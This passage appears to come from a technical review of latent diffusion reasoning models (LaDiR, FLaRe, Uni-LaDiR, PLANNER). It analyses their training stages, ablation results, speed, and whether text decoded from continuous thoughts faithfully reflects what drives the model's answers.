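The second training stage uses rollouts to prepare the model for its own errors. The model generates all the blocks of a solution from noise and then computes the answer loss on them. To save time, Kang and colleagues use 10 denoising steps per block in these rollouts instead of 50, and they generate the same number of blocks as the written solution has.

The gradient of the answer loss flows back through the denoising steps. For a single block, let $y_0$ be the starting noise, $y_N$ the finished thought, and $y_{k+1} = y_k - \Delta\, u_\theta(y_k, s_k, Q)$ the step between successive states. The same weights $\theta$ serve the denoiser and the reader, and the gradient has a part for each:

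$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{answer}}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{answer}}}{\partial \theta} \;-\; \Delta \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{answer}}}{\partial y_N}\,\frac{\partial y_N}{\partial y_{k+1}}\,\frac{\partial u_\theta(y_k, s_k, Q)}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first term improves the reader while holding the thought fixed, and the sum changes how the model denoises. Suppose the reader outputs the correct answer, 21, only if a certain number in the thought exceeds 1.5, and the rollout ends with that number at 1.4. The sum then adjusts the velocity at every step so that the number ends a little higher in the next rollout.

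Kang and colleagues keep the flow loss during this stage to prevent the thoughts from collapsing, which they say happens to Coconut without its gradual training curriculum. The answer loss depends on a thought only through the answer it leads to. On its own, it would be low for thoughts that contain only the answer, 21, or for empty thoughts if the reader could solve the problem from the question.

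The second stage, rollout training, raised LaDiR's accuracy from 57.8% to 84.8% on GSM8K and from 30.7% to 46.2% on MATH. Its average over the seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.9%, below Coconut's 31.9%, to 43.5%. LaDiR therefore needs rollout training to match explicit reasoning chains. But the comparison removes the whole stage at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from training the reader on generated blocks, training the denoiser to continue from them, or passing the gradient through the denoising steps.

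The stage may also make each block depend less on the one before it. The training objective stays the same, so the flow target for Ann's second block is still the code for 18 + 3 = 21, even if the first generated block contains a 16. The model can therefore learn to produce a correct second step after a wrong first one. This helps accuracy, but it also means an error in the decoded text may not have affected the answer.

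### FLaRe's first stage

FLaRe generates only one code of eight slots, so no errors pass from block to block. A single language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters in most experiments, both denoises the code and uses it to produce the answer.

Ouali and colleagues found that the choice of noise levels in flow training matters a great deal. Drawing $s$ uniformly between 0 and 1 gave the worst results of all the distributions they tried. FLaRe instead draws

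$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(2,\, 0.8^2).$$

The median noise level is then 0.88, and fewer than 1% of draws fall below 0.5. Training favors high noise because at lower levels the model mainly learns to make small corrections to codes that are nearly intact.

Even a state that looks like almost pure noise often still identifies the chain it came from, so the denoiser hardly needs the question. FLaRe scales its codes so that each of the 4,096 numbers has unit variance, which puts two unrelated codes about $\sqrt{2 \times 4096} \approx 90$ apart. If a noisy state came from one of two such codes, the best possible guess at its source has an error probability of $\Phi\big(-45\,(1-s)/s\big)$. That is less than one in a billion at $s = 0.88$, about 8% at $s = 0.97$ and 32% at $s = 0.99$. Chains that share a plan and differ in one value have closer codes, so they become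 hard to tell apart at lower noise levels. At inference the model starts at $s = 1$, where it has only the question to work from.

Training on several solutions to the same question also improves the denoiser. GSM8K-Aug, the main training set, has 385,000 questions, most with only one symbolic chain. Ouali and colleagues used a larger language model to write alternative chains and kept 216,000 that passed checks of the arithmetic, the final answer and the meaning. Adding these raised direct accuracy from 51.9% to 54.0% and decoded accuracy from 56.7% to 59.7%. Adding new questions in the same style raised only decoded accuracy, to 58.5%, and adding questions in a different style lowered both scores. With one chain per question, every noise draw has the same target, so training does little to teach the model to turn different noise into different solutions.

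Each training step also includes an answer pass, in which the model predicts the answer from the question and a code $z_{\mathrm{ans}}$. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}} - \log p_\theta(a \mid Q, z_{\mathrm{ans}}).$$

Half of the time, $z_{\mathrm{ans}}$ is a lightly noised code, $(1-\rho)\,z_0 + \rho\, e$, with $\rho$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.3. The other half, it is the model's endpoint estimate $\hat z_{0\mid s}$, which the model computes in one step from the noisy state using the guided velocity. Ouali and colleagues compared this mixture with four alternatives.

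| What the answer pass reads | Direct | Decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Exact codes | 45.7% | 57.2% |
| Noised codes | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| Endpoint estimates only | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| Mixture, with gradients through the estimates | 50.2% | 56.6% |
| Mixture, without those gradients | 53.3% | 57.3% |

Decoded accuracy hardly changes across the five versions, so the thoughts are about equally good in all of them, but the reader uses them better in some versions than in others. With exact codes, direct accuracy is 11.5 points below decoded accuracy, and the mixture cuts this gap to 4 points. Random noise on the codes barely helps, which suggests that the denoiser's errors have a structure that random noise lacks.

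Passing gradients through the endpoint estimates lowered direct accuracy by three points. Ouali and colleagues attribute this to a conflict with the flow loss. A likely reason is that at high noise levels the flow loss pulls the estimate towards an average over several possible chains, while the answer loss pulls it towards something that gives a definite answer.

With all of these choices combined, the first stage reaches 55.3% direct and 61.3% decoded accuracy. Some mismatch between training and inference remains. The endpoint estimates in training start from noisy versions of a correct code, and by the calculation above, the chain can usually still be recovered from those. A thought at inference starts from pure noise, and its errors build up over 20 guided steps.

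### Self-training on thoughts that decode correctly

FLaRe's second stage trains on the model's own rollouts. It uses 100,000 new questions with answers but no written solutions, and works through them 1,024 at a time:

1. Generate eight thoughts per question from noise, in 20 steps each, with a moving average of the model's weights.
2. Decode every thought into a symbolic chain, without giving the decoder the question.
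3. Keep all distinct chains that end in the correct answer, and drop any question that has none.
4. Encode the kept chains again to get clean codes, which become new flow targets.
5. Make 16 updates to the model. In each, compute the flow loss on some of the new codes and on some first-stage data, then generate a fresh thought from noise in 10 steps and compute the answer loss on it, with gradients through all 10 steps.

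The loss for each update is

$$\mathcal{L} = 5\,\big[0.75\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}^{\mathrm{new}} + 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}^{\mathrm{old}}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta\big(a \mid Q,\, G_\theta(Q, e)\big)\big],$$

where $G_\theta(Q, e)$ is the thought that the 10-step rollout produces from noise $e$. At the start of the stage, about 65% of the questions have at least one thought that decodes to the right answer, and those questions have 2.5 to 2.7 distinct correct chains on average. To get this variety, Ouali and colleagues shift the eight noise draws for a question so that they sum to zero, then rescale them so that each is still standard Gaussian noise. In a pilot with 16 draws, this raised the median number of distinct chains per question from one to two without lowering the share of correct ones.

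The following table shows what happens when one part of the loop changes.

| Version | Direct | Decoded |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 55.3% | 61.3% |
| Full second stage | 59.1% | 62.6% |
| No answer loss | 55.1% | 60.7% |
| Answer loss without gradients through the rollout | 56.8% | 60.0% |
| Answer loss on a 1-step rollout | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| Answer loss on a 5-step rollout | 58.8% | 61.9% |
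| No check of the decoded answer | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| No flow loss on the new codes | 59.0% | 61.6% |
| No first-stage data | 59.0% | 62.5% |
| Generated thoughts as flow targets, not re-encoded text | 58.4% | 62.2% |

Each score comes from one training run and has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so differences below a point mean little. The overall gain of 3.8 points in direct accuracy is more reliable, because the second stage also added 3.8 points with a 0.5B model and 2.7 with a 3B model. The gain of 1.3 points in decoded accuracy could be due to chance.

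Without the answer loss, the second stage brings no improvement, so training the denoiser to reproduce thoughts that decode correctly is not enough to improve the answers. If the answer loss adjusts the reader but not the denoising, direct accuracy rises by 1.5 points over the first stage. Passing the gradient through the full rollout adds another 2.3 points, so more than half of the improvement comes from changing how the model generates its thoughts.

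Training the flow on the selected codes improves accuracy only slightly. Leaving out the flow loss on them lowers direct accuracy by 0.1 points and decoded accuracy by one point. Keeping that loss but skipping the check lowers both by about two points, so training on unchecked chains is apparently worse than training on no new chains.

Re-encoding the text also makes little difference to accuracy, but it changes what the model learns to produce. Suppose a generated thought for Ann's problem doesn't quite match any clean code but decodes to 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. If the thought were used directly as a flow target, the model would learn to reproduce all of it, including whatever the decoder ignored. Re-encoding the two equations gives the encoder's code for them, so the target contains only what the decoded text supports. Over many rounds, this should keep the thoughts from drifting away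 from the codes the decoder was trained on. FLaRe's second stage makes only about one pass over its questions, which may be too little training for such drift to show.

### Accuracy and speed

The main competing methods also reason in continuous vectors, but they work in the language model's own internal states instead of an autoencoder's latent space. CODI feeds its thoughts back one at a time, like Coconut, and learns them from a teacher that reasons in an explicit chain. PCCoT and KaVa each update all their thoughts together over a few rounds, and KaVa learns from a compressed record of its teacher's attention states. The table gives direct accuracy on GSM8K.

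| Method | 0.5B | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 28.2% | 36.1% | 45.3% |
| PCCoT | 30.6% | 53.4% | 57.4% |
| CODI | 39.1% | 55.6% | 59.5% |
| KaVa | 46.9% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| FLaRe, both stages | 53.8% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Explicit chain | 59.7% | 62.5% | 72.4% |

FLaRe outperforms the other latent methods at the two smaller sizes and roughly ties with KaVa at 3B, but it also trained on the 216,000 alternative chains and 100,000 extra questions that these competitors did not use. At 1B, it scores 55.3% after its first stage alone, slightly behind CODI and KaVa, so its lead depends on a later stage that uses new questions. Ouali and colleagues reply that FLaRe needs the extra data because its base model has never been trained to denoise, whereas most of the other methods build on skills that a language model already has. That explanation is fair, but the comparison still doesn't show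 which method is better with equal data.

On SVAMP, a set of simpler problems that often include an irrelevant number, the 1B version of FLaRe scored 58.8%, compared with 61.1% for CODI and 66.5% for explicit chains. Irrelevant numbers are rare in the training questions.

For the speed comparison, Ouali and colleagues ran the 1B models on one graphics card, one question at a time.

| Method | Accuracy | Median time |
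|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 30.3% | 40 ms |
| PCCoT | 54.1% | 69 ms |
| CODI | 55.6% | 136 ms |
| Explicit chain | 59.3% | 267 ms |
| FLaRe, 2 steps | 57.4% | 68 ms |
| FLaRe, 20 steps | 59.1% | 461 ms |
| FLaRe, 20 steps, answer taken from the decoded text | 62.6% | 959 ms |

The headline claim is that FLaRe reaches 97% of the accuracy of explicit chains in a quarter of the time. This result is for two denoising steps, compared with an explicit-chain model that scores 59.3%. The same version reaches 92% of the accuracy of the stronger explicit-chain model in the accuracy comparison, which scores 62.5%. With 20 steps, FLaRe is slower than writing out the chain, although these symbolic chains are unusually short. One denoising step takes about as long as generating two or three tokens, so 20 steps would save time on chains longer than about 45 tokens.

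Decoding the thoughts into text adds half a second per question, because the decoder is a 3B model that writes word by word. Generating a thought in 20 steps and decoding it takes 3.6 times as long as writing an explicit chain, which needs no decoding. Answers from the decoded text are also better than the model's own, but the larger decoder contributes to them.

### Uni-LaDiR: useful thoughts with no decoder

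In FLaRe and LaDiR, the autoencoder is fully trained before the denoiser's training begins, so the answer loss cannot change what the decoder produces from a code. *Uni-LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops both this separation and the decoder. Its model answers questions about images and controls robot arms. During training, its reasoning steps can be sentences, images, 3D point clouds or robot states, and an encoder turns each step, whatever its type, into a block of four slots.

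The encoder does not learn by reconstruction. Its blocks have to help predict what comes next:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cont}} = \sum_{i=2}^{K} \ell(\hat r_i, r_i) + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cont}} + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the content of step $i$, and $\hat r_i$ is the model's prediction of it from the task and the blocks before step $i$. The loss $\ell$ is the usual token loss for text and a squared error for everything else. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}}$ penalises errors in the final answer or action, which the model predicts from all the blocks.

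The flow loss trains the model to generate the blocks, and no gradient passes from it into the target codes. Training therefore can't lower this loss by shrinking the codes directly, as it could with the denoising loss in LDLM. The flow loss still changes the encoder, because the same language model is both encoder and denoiser. Training the two together gave average scores 12.7% higher, in relative terms, than training the encoder first and then freezing it.

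No part of Uni-LaDiR turns a block back into the step it came from. In training, the text the model writes from its thoughts is a later step, and at inference it produces only the answer or the action. In Ann's problem, the first block, made from 9 × 2 = 18, has to help the model predict 18 + 3 = 21 and the final answer. It needs to keep the 18, but the loss doesn't require it to keep the 9, which is in the question anyway. The second block is the last, so it only has to help with the final answer and could hold just the 21. Someone could train a decoder on the finished codes afterwards, but it could only guess at details the encoder wasn't trained to keep.

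These thoughts are still useful. On V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in images, the model answered 89.5% correctly with its own thoughts and 50.8% with thoughts from another example. On RLBench's robot tasks, the same swap lowered the success rate from 87.0% to 51.0%. When Kang and colleagues trained the shared encoder to reconstruct each step instead, the average score across six benchmarks fell by 9.2 points.

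That result may not carry over to arithmetic, because FLaRe's symbolic chains contain almost nothing except the reasoning, whereas reconstructing an image preserves many features irrelevant to the question. The result still shows that a thought can strongly influence the answer without being readable, and that requiring thoughts to be readable can reduce accuracy.

### What each loss does to the decoded text

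In FLaRe and LaDiR, the flow loss is the main reason that thoughts can be decoded. Its targets are codes that the encoder made from readable text, so it moves generated thoughts closer to the kind of codes the decoder was trained on. FLaRe's decoded accuracy stayed within two points regardless of what the answer pass read, which fits this explanation. The effect is limited because the flow loss measures only the distance between codes and does not involve the text.

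The answer loss does not involve the decoder, so when its gradient reaches the denoiser, it pushes the denoiser toward any change to the thought that makes the right answer more probable, whether or not the decoded text changes too. FLaRe's autoencoder training adds noise to a code and trains the decoder to return the original chain. If the numbers in a code have unit variance, the noise moves the code by about 46, or half the distance between two unrelated codes. Many changes of that size leave the text the same, although much smaller changes in some directions would alter it. A thought could therefore carry the 21 in a form that the answer reader uses but that does not affect the decoded text.

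In the ablations, the answer loss did not reduce decoded accuracy, which was 62.6% with it and 60.7% without it. But the thoughts could contain a second copy of the answer that the decoder ignores, and decoded accuracy would not reveal it. Every version in the ablations also kept some flow loss, either on new codes or on first-stage data, so the ablations don't show how far the answer loss would move the thoughts without flow loss.

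Only FLaRe's selection step uses the decoder during this training. It favours thoughts that decode well, and re-encoding draws later thoughts towards the clean codes of the selected chains. Selection checks only the last number, so a chain with 9 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 21 would pass, as would a poor thought that the decoder happened to repair. Selection also never compares the decoded answer with the direct one; the two become more alike because training pushes both towards the correct answer. If none of the eight thoughts for a question decodes to that answer, the question drops out of the round, so nothing in this stage trains the decoded text to show the mistake behind a wrong answer.

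## Decoding the states partway through denoising

The decoder accepts any set of vectors of the right shape, so it can also write text from a partly denoised thought. Decoding at several noise levels gives a sequence of texts for one question. Kang and colleagues print two such sequences for LaDiR and interpret them as self-correction, in which the model makes arithmetic errors in early steps and fixes them later. If that is right, a reader could see which ideas the model discarded along the way, which the finished thought doesn't show.

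### LaDiR's two sequences

The first sequence comes from a Countdown puzzle, where the task is to make 81 from 43, 9, 54 and 25. LaDiR works on the whole solution in a single block of four slots.

| Noise level | Decoded text |
|---|---|
| 1 | a few meaningless characters |
| 0.8 | 43 + 8 = 51, 54 − 24 = 30, 51 + 30 = 81 |
| 0.7 | 43 + 10 = 53, 54 − 25 = 28, 53 + 28 = 81 |
| 0.6 | 43 + 9 = 52, 54 − 27 = 27, 52 + 27 = 79 |
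| 0.5 | 43 + 9 = 52, 54 − 25 = 29, 52 + 28 = 80 |
| 0.4 | 43 + 9 = 52, 54 − 25 = 29, 52 + 30 = 82 |
| 0.25 and 0 | 43 + 9 = 52, 54 − 25 = 29, 52 + 29 = 81 |

Of the 15 equations between noise levels 0.8 and 0.4, only 54 − 25 = 28 is false. The other faulty equations are true but use the wrong numbers, so "arithmetic errors" doesn't quite describe them. At 0.8, all three equations are true and the total is 81, but the puzzle contains no 8 or 24. The decoder isn't given the puzzle, so it can't check whether these numbers are available. It can do such sums itself, so the true equations are only weak evidence that the code held correct results.

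The wrong numbers probably come from the decoder's input. At 0.5 the decoder writes 54 − 25 = 29 and then uses 28 in the next equation, although it could have copied the 29. Over the sequence that number is 30, 28, 27, 28, 30 and finally 29. The 9 first appears as 8 and 10, and the 25 appears as 24 and 27. Every wrong value is within 2 of the right one. Throughout, the plan is to add the first two numbers, subtract the fourth from the third, and add the results.

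The second sequence is for a GSM8K problem in which Brandon's iPhone is four times as old as Ben's, Ben's is two times older than Suzy's, and Suzy's is 1 year old. LaDiR uses two blocks and correctly answers that Brandon's is 8 years old.

| Noise level | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a few repeated words and numbers | garbled characters |
| 0.9 | Alice is 1, Bob is 2 years older than Alice, so Bob is 2 = 1 + 1 | someone's Instagram is four times as old as Ben's, so Ben's is 1 × 4 = 4 |
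| 0.8 | Suzy is 1, Ben is two times older, so Ben is 2 × 1 = 2 | Brandon's phone is four times as old as Ben's, so it is 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 0.7 and below | the same calculation, now about iPhones | the same calculation, now about iPhones |

(The entries are paraphrases. The decoded texts are full sentences, and the one for the second block at 0.8 ends in stray web formatting code.)

The question does not mention Alice, Bob or Instagram. Kang and colleagues treat these words as noise that the model learns to ignore while it focuses on the relations between the ages, and they conclude that denoising works at the level of meaning. The relations appear early, but some are wrong. At 0.9, "two times older" has become "2 years older", and the calculation matches neither phrase, since someone 2 years older than a one-year-old is 3.

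LaDiR starts on the second block only after finishing the first, although the two columns make them look simultaneous. The finished first block, which decodes to an age of 2 for Ben's iPhone, is already part of the model's input when the second block decodes to 1 × 4 = 4. The wrong 1 therefore does not come from an unfinished first step.

### What the decoder was given

Kang and colleagues don't say whether they decoded the noisy state or the endpoint estimate, and their notation fits either. Their output at $s = 1$ is meaningless and they label it as random noise, which suggests they decoded the noisy state, since that state is random noise at that point. An endpoint estimate at $s = 1$ already depends on the question, and in FLaRe more than a third of such estimates decode to the right answer.

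The output at 0.9 suggests that the decoded text comes from the endpoint estimate rather than the noisy state. On the straight path, the state at 0.9 is one part code to nine parts noise, and LaDiR makes it noisier by starting from noise at twice the training scale. A decoder would have to tolerate a lot of noise to write a sentence with the right ages from such a state. LaDiR's decoder may be that tolerant, because its training added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the codes. How much that noise distorts the codes depends on their scale, which Kang and colleagues don't report.

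The paper doesn't specify whether the decoder received noisy states or endpoint estimates, and the meaning of the sequences depends on which it was. If the decoder received noisy states, it may have wrongly produced an 8 while the denoiser was predicting a 9 all along. If it received endpoint estimates, the 8 reflects the denoiser's prediction at that moment.

### Coarse drafts and late mistakes in PLANNER

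Zhang and colleagues decoded PLANNER's hotel reviews and news summaries in the same way. They don't name the decoder's input either, but here the endpoint estimate is more likely. In one summary, the text at time 0.95 is already about police, a shooting and a car, as is the article. At that time, the standard cosine schedule gives the code a weight of only 0.08, and PLANNER used an even noisier schedule for summaries. (PLANNER's times run from noise at 1 to a clean code at 0, but they don't equal $s$ exactly.)

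Zhang and colleagues describe the progression as coarse to fine. The hotel review starts as general praise, with great staff and a recommendation, and then gains details that come and go. A golf course appears only at times 0.6 and 0.5, and two water slides appear only at 0.5. The swimming pools last until 0.1 but are missing from the final review, which has two restaurants, two hot tubs and special praise for a bartender. All ten versions are positive, as the sentiment label requires. The hotel doesn't exist, so it is hard to call any of these changes a correction.

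The news summary can be checked against its article, and some of its changes make it less accurate. The article reports the arrest of Hong Young after several shootings in Maryland. His surname first appears at 0.80, as part of "Young man". The decoded name is then Lee Young, Hong Lee and Hong Young Lee before it is correct at 0.50. It changes to Hong Young Li at 0.35 and is correct again from 0.25 onwards. According to the article, a gun in the car matched evidence from the shootings. In the decoded text, the gun matches surveillance images instead from 0.30, and in the last two versions it matches forensic DNA, which the article never mentions.

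Zhang and colleagues found that most hallucinations appear late in generation, while the model is adding detail. In a test of 256 summaries, most of their quality measures still improved as generation went on. Later text is therefore better on average, but a change to an earlier statement isn't necessarily a correction.

The PLANNER paper also measured the denoiser's predictions with a score called AuBLEU. The test adds noise to real texts at 20 levels, has the denoiser predict the clean version from each, and compares the resulting text with the original using BLEU. AuBLEU is the area under the curve of BLEU against noise level. On hotel reviews, PLANNER scored 38.6 and Diffusion-LM scored 26.2. On XSum, PLANNER scored 57.9 and Genie, which like Diffusion-LM works on word embeddings, scored 30.9. But each noisy state in this test was made from an existing text and may still identify it.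 Good AuBLEU scores therefore don't show that early estimates are meaningful during generation, when there is no original text to recover.

### Why an early decoding can mislead

Early endpoint estimates are averages over several possible codes, as the background section explained. A formula for the case of two codes shows how the average turns into one of them. Suppose a question has two equally common solutions, and one number in the code is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. At noise level $s$, a state $z$ made from +1 is normally distributed around $1 - s$ with standard deviation $s$, and a state made from −1 is distributed in the same way around $-(1 - s)$. The ratio of the two densities gives odds of $e^{2(1-s)z/s^2}$ in favour of +1. The best estimate under a squared error is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which works out as

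$$\hat z_{0\mid s} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{(1-s)\,z}{s^2}\right).$$

The table applies the formula to three states.

| Noise level $s$ | State $z$ | Endpoint estimate | Probability of the first solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.00 | almost 100% |

At $s = 0.8$ the estimate is 0.09, which is the best possible prediction from that state but is not the code of either solution. The decoder cannot show that both solutions are still possible, and it will usually produce one fluent text.

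In a code with thousands of numbers, the candidates agree on some and differ on others. The average is accurate where they agree and blurred where they differ. If most of the likely solutions to a puzzle share a plan and differ in their values, an early estimate will decode to the right plan with uncertain values, as in the Countdown sequence. Where the code settles nothing, the decoder can fall back on what is common in its training text. Alice and Bob are stock names in exercises, so their appearance may say more about the decoder than about the thought. (This assumes that the decoder received endpoint estimates. A noisy state could produce similar text, because the decoder would also have to guess what the noise had hidden.)

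PLANNER shows directly what a decoder does with an average. Zhang and colleagues mixed the codes of two real reviews and decoded the mixtures, without noise or denoising. One review praises a Hawaiian resort with a big pool and a waterslide. The other admires a hotel lobby but complains that the room smelled of mildew. A mixture with 60% of the second code decodes to a review of a fabulous resort whose beach is old and smells of mildew. Neither guest mentioned a beach, but someone who saw only this text might think the model had considered a complaint about one.

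In the two-code example, the sign of the starting noise determines where an exact run without added noise ends. The estimate and the velocity are both zero at $z = 0$, so the run can't cross from positive to negative, and a positive start ends at +1. Yet the estimate at $s = 1$ is 0 whatever the starting noise. For a start at 0.5, the estimates at noise levels 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 are 0, 0.13, 0.66 and 1.00. Their decodings would look as if the outcome were being settled gradually, even though it was fixed before the first step.

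Classifier-free guidance also makes partly denoised states harder to interpret, because it exaggerates the question's effect on the endpoint estimate. At the strength of 4 that FLaRe and LaDiR use, an estimate of 0.3 with the question and 0.1 without it becomes a guided estimate of 0.9, which looks like a confident +1 although the evidence for it is weak. Estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 become 2.6, far beyond either code. PLANNER, which also uses guidance, limits this overshoot by clipping extreme values after every step. Text decoded from a guided estimate can therefore look more definite than the denoiser's own prediction, or contain errors caused by the overshoot.

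### What more denoising steps change

Varying the number of denoising steps and testing on a whole benchmark gives better evidence than single examples. Ouali and colleagues ran FLaRe on GSM8K with different numbers of steps and recorded both readings of the resulting thoughts.

| Steps | First stage, direct | First stage, decoded | Both stages, direct | Both stages, decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
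| 1 | 55.3% | 40.6% | 56.7% | 36.6% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| 20 | 55.3% | 61.3% | 59.1% | 62.6% |

(The first-stage figures for five steps come from adding the reported gains to the one-step scores.)

After both training stages, increasing the denoising steps from one to 20 raises decoded accuracy by 26 points and direct accuracy by 2.4. Most of the gain in decoded accuracy comes from the early steps. For the first-stage model, adding a second step raises decoded accuracy from 40.6% to 58.2%. Doubling the steps from 20 to 40 lowered neither model's accuracy by more than a point.

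The results of these short runs differ from the intermediate results of a long run. After five of 20 steps, a long run is at $s = 0.75$ and its state is still mostly noise. A five-step run has reached $s = 0$ by then, but its larger steps are less accurate. In the two-code example, with a starting value of 0.5, a two-step run ends at 0.46, while a run with very small steps has an endpoint estimate of 0.66 when it passes $s = 0.5$. A one-step run ends at 0 and a five-step run at 1.00, so here too a few steps are enough.

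The one-step run is an exception because its thought is also the first endpoint estimate of a 20-step run from the same noise. The 36.6% therefore measures how often that first estimate, with guidance, decodes to the right answer.

After one step, the direct reading is 20 percentage points more accurate than the decoded reading. So on at least 265 of the 1,319 questions, the model answers correctly from a thought that decodes to a wrong answer. Extra steps have little effect on the direct reading, which Ouali and colleagues attribute to the answer reader's training on one-step estimates. The decoder wasn't trained on these estimates.

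Unlike the decoder, the answer reader also sees the question. The question alone explains part of the gap, since the model answers 39.3% of problems correctly with no thought. The rough thought adds another 17 points, and it could do so even if it held only a plan. Suppose the one-step thought for Ann's problem represents "double the age, then add 3" but leaves the age unclear. The decoder might write 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 19, while the answer reader could take the correct age, 9, from the question and get 21. This would fit the Countdown sequence, where the plan was clear before the values were. The accuracies alone can't confirm this explanation, because a thought with an unclear plan and a clear final answer would give the same scores.

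Self-training widened the one-step gap from about 15 points after the first stage to about 20 after the second. Decoded accuracy fell four points, while direct accuracy rose slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the change is not certain, but it is what one would expect from an answer loss that rewards thoughts for leading to the right answer and not for being readable.

LaDiR depends much more on the number of denoising steps. Kang and colleagues report that its average score on the seven mathematics benchmarks rises by 11.7 points between five and 10 steps, and by another 9.8 points between 10 and 50. If the main result used 50 steps, five steps would give only about 22%. These are all direct readings, so extra denoising clearly improves the answers here.

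LaDiR's extra steps may help by producing cleaner codes, even if the plan in each block stays the same, so the improvement doesn't show that LaDiR reconsiders its reasoning. Ouali and colleagues point out that LaDiR does not train its answers on one-step estimates and that its errors accumulate from block to block. With few steps, every block may be slightly blurred, and in a problem with seven blocks, each one could introduce an error. FLaRe has one block and a reader trained on rough thoughts, and its answers hardly improve after the first step.

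### Revised reasoning or a sharper code

A person revising a solution starts with a definite solution and changes it to a different one, usually because something was wrong with the first. Showing that a denoising run does the same would require an early estimate that represents a particular solution, rather than an average of several, followed by a change to another. Fluent decoded text can't establish that an estimate represents a particular solution, because the decoder also produces fluent text from averages.

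A sequence of texts also exaggerates how abruptly the thought changes, because the text can jump while the code changes smoothly. Suppose the decoder always picks the most probable token, and the probability of 28 falls from 51% at one noise level to 49% at the next. The number in the text can then change even though the code has barely changed. The changes from 28 to 30 to 29 in the Countdown sequence could be jumps of this kind.

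That sequence also fits poorly with the idea that the model checks its work. The decoded total starts at the target of 81, is still 81 at 0.7, then goes to 79, 80 and 82 before returning to 81. Checking the total would give no reason to change it from 81. The model might have let the total change temporarily while replacing the unavailable 8 and 24, but the near misses above and below each number look more like values gradually becoming more precise.

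The iPhone problem is a more plausible case of revision. Between 0.9 and 0.8, an addition becomes a multiplication in the first block, and 1 × 4 becomes 2 × 4 in the second. These changes affect the reasoning, not just a value. But they occur at very high noise, where an average or a misread state is most likely, and "2 years older" is close in wording to "two times older". Kang and colleagues chose both examples as illustrations and don't report how often such changes occur across a test set.

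Denoising may still involve computation. LaDiR solves about three quarters of four-number Countdown puzzles from the numbers alone, so some part of the process must find a combination that works. In the printed example, though, the hard part of the puzzle, choosing which numbers to add and which to subtract, is already done at $s = 0.8$, the first noise level with legible text. The decoded sequence therefore doesn't show how that choice was made.

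## Whether the answer follows what the decoder shows

We can ask three separate questions about text decoded from a finished thought: whether it makes sense, whether it contains the right intermediate results, and whether the answer depends on those results. For Ann's problem, the text may be fluent arithmetic but contain 16 instead of 18. It may also contain the correct 18 even though the model computed its answer, 21, directly from the question.

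Kang and colleagues argue that building LaDiR's latent space with an autoencoder makes each reasoning step explicit and therefore more transparent, and their printed examples show that its thoughts can decode into sensible text. But a handful of examples can't show how often the decoded values are right, or that the answer depends on them. The decoder would write the same equations for Gretchen's coins if the answer reader had ignored the blocks and worked out the 70 from the question. LaDiR's large accuracy gain from reasoning makes it unlikely that the reader ignores the blocks altogether, but it doesn't show which part of their content matters.

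### Injecting a thought made for another question

For FLaRe, Ouali and colleagues tested whether the model's answer depends on its thought by giving it a thought that conflicts with the question. They changed one number in a question to make a "twin" with a different answer. In the twin of Ann's problem, she is 8 instead of 9, so the chain becomes 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 19. The model generated a thought for the twin, then answered the original question with that thought in place of its own. An answer of 19 follows the twin's thought, 21 follows the original question, and any other number follows neither.

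Ouali and colleagues built 824 such pairs from the GSM8K test set. They changed only numbers that appear once in the question and are used in only one step of the solution. All results had to be whole numbers, and neither the new number nor the new answer could appear in the original solution.

They ran the same test on explicit chains and on three latent methods without an autoencoder. Two of these, Coconut and CODI, feed their thoughts back one at a time, while the third, PCCoT, updates all of them together. Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with thoughts. The versions in the table all use Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The last column counts only the pairs on which the model answers both the question and its twin correctly without injection.

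| Method | Follows the thought | Neither | Keeps the original answer | Follows, both answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit chain | 97.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 39.7% | 51.6% | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, both stages | 37.3% | 47.7% | 15.0% | 76.1% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 48.4% | 19.8% | 68.4% |
| PCCoT | 27.7% | 51.6% | 20.8% | 62.3% |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 63.2% | 29.5% | 19.2% |

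The gap between 97.2% and 39.7% exaggerates the difference between explicit chains and FLaRe. The explicit chain in this test is the correct solution to the twin and ends in the twin's answer, so the model only has to copy the last number. FLaRe gets a thought that it generated itself, which is often wrong, so its answer can follow the thought and still not match the twin's answer. When its answer matched neither problem's answer, the model nearly always got the twin wrong without injection too (98% of these pairs after the first stage and 96% after both).

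The last column mostly removes this problem, and its 91.4% is strong evidence that FLaRe's answers depend on its thoughts after the first stage, because a reader that ignored the thought would have given the original answer. But the column covers fewer than half of the 824 pairs. The answer followed the thought on about 327 pairs overall, so if that happened on 91.4% of the pairs in this group, the group has at most about 358 pairs. These pairs are also the ones that are easy for the model, and the group is different for each method.

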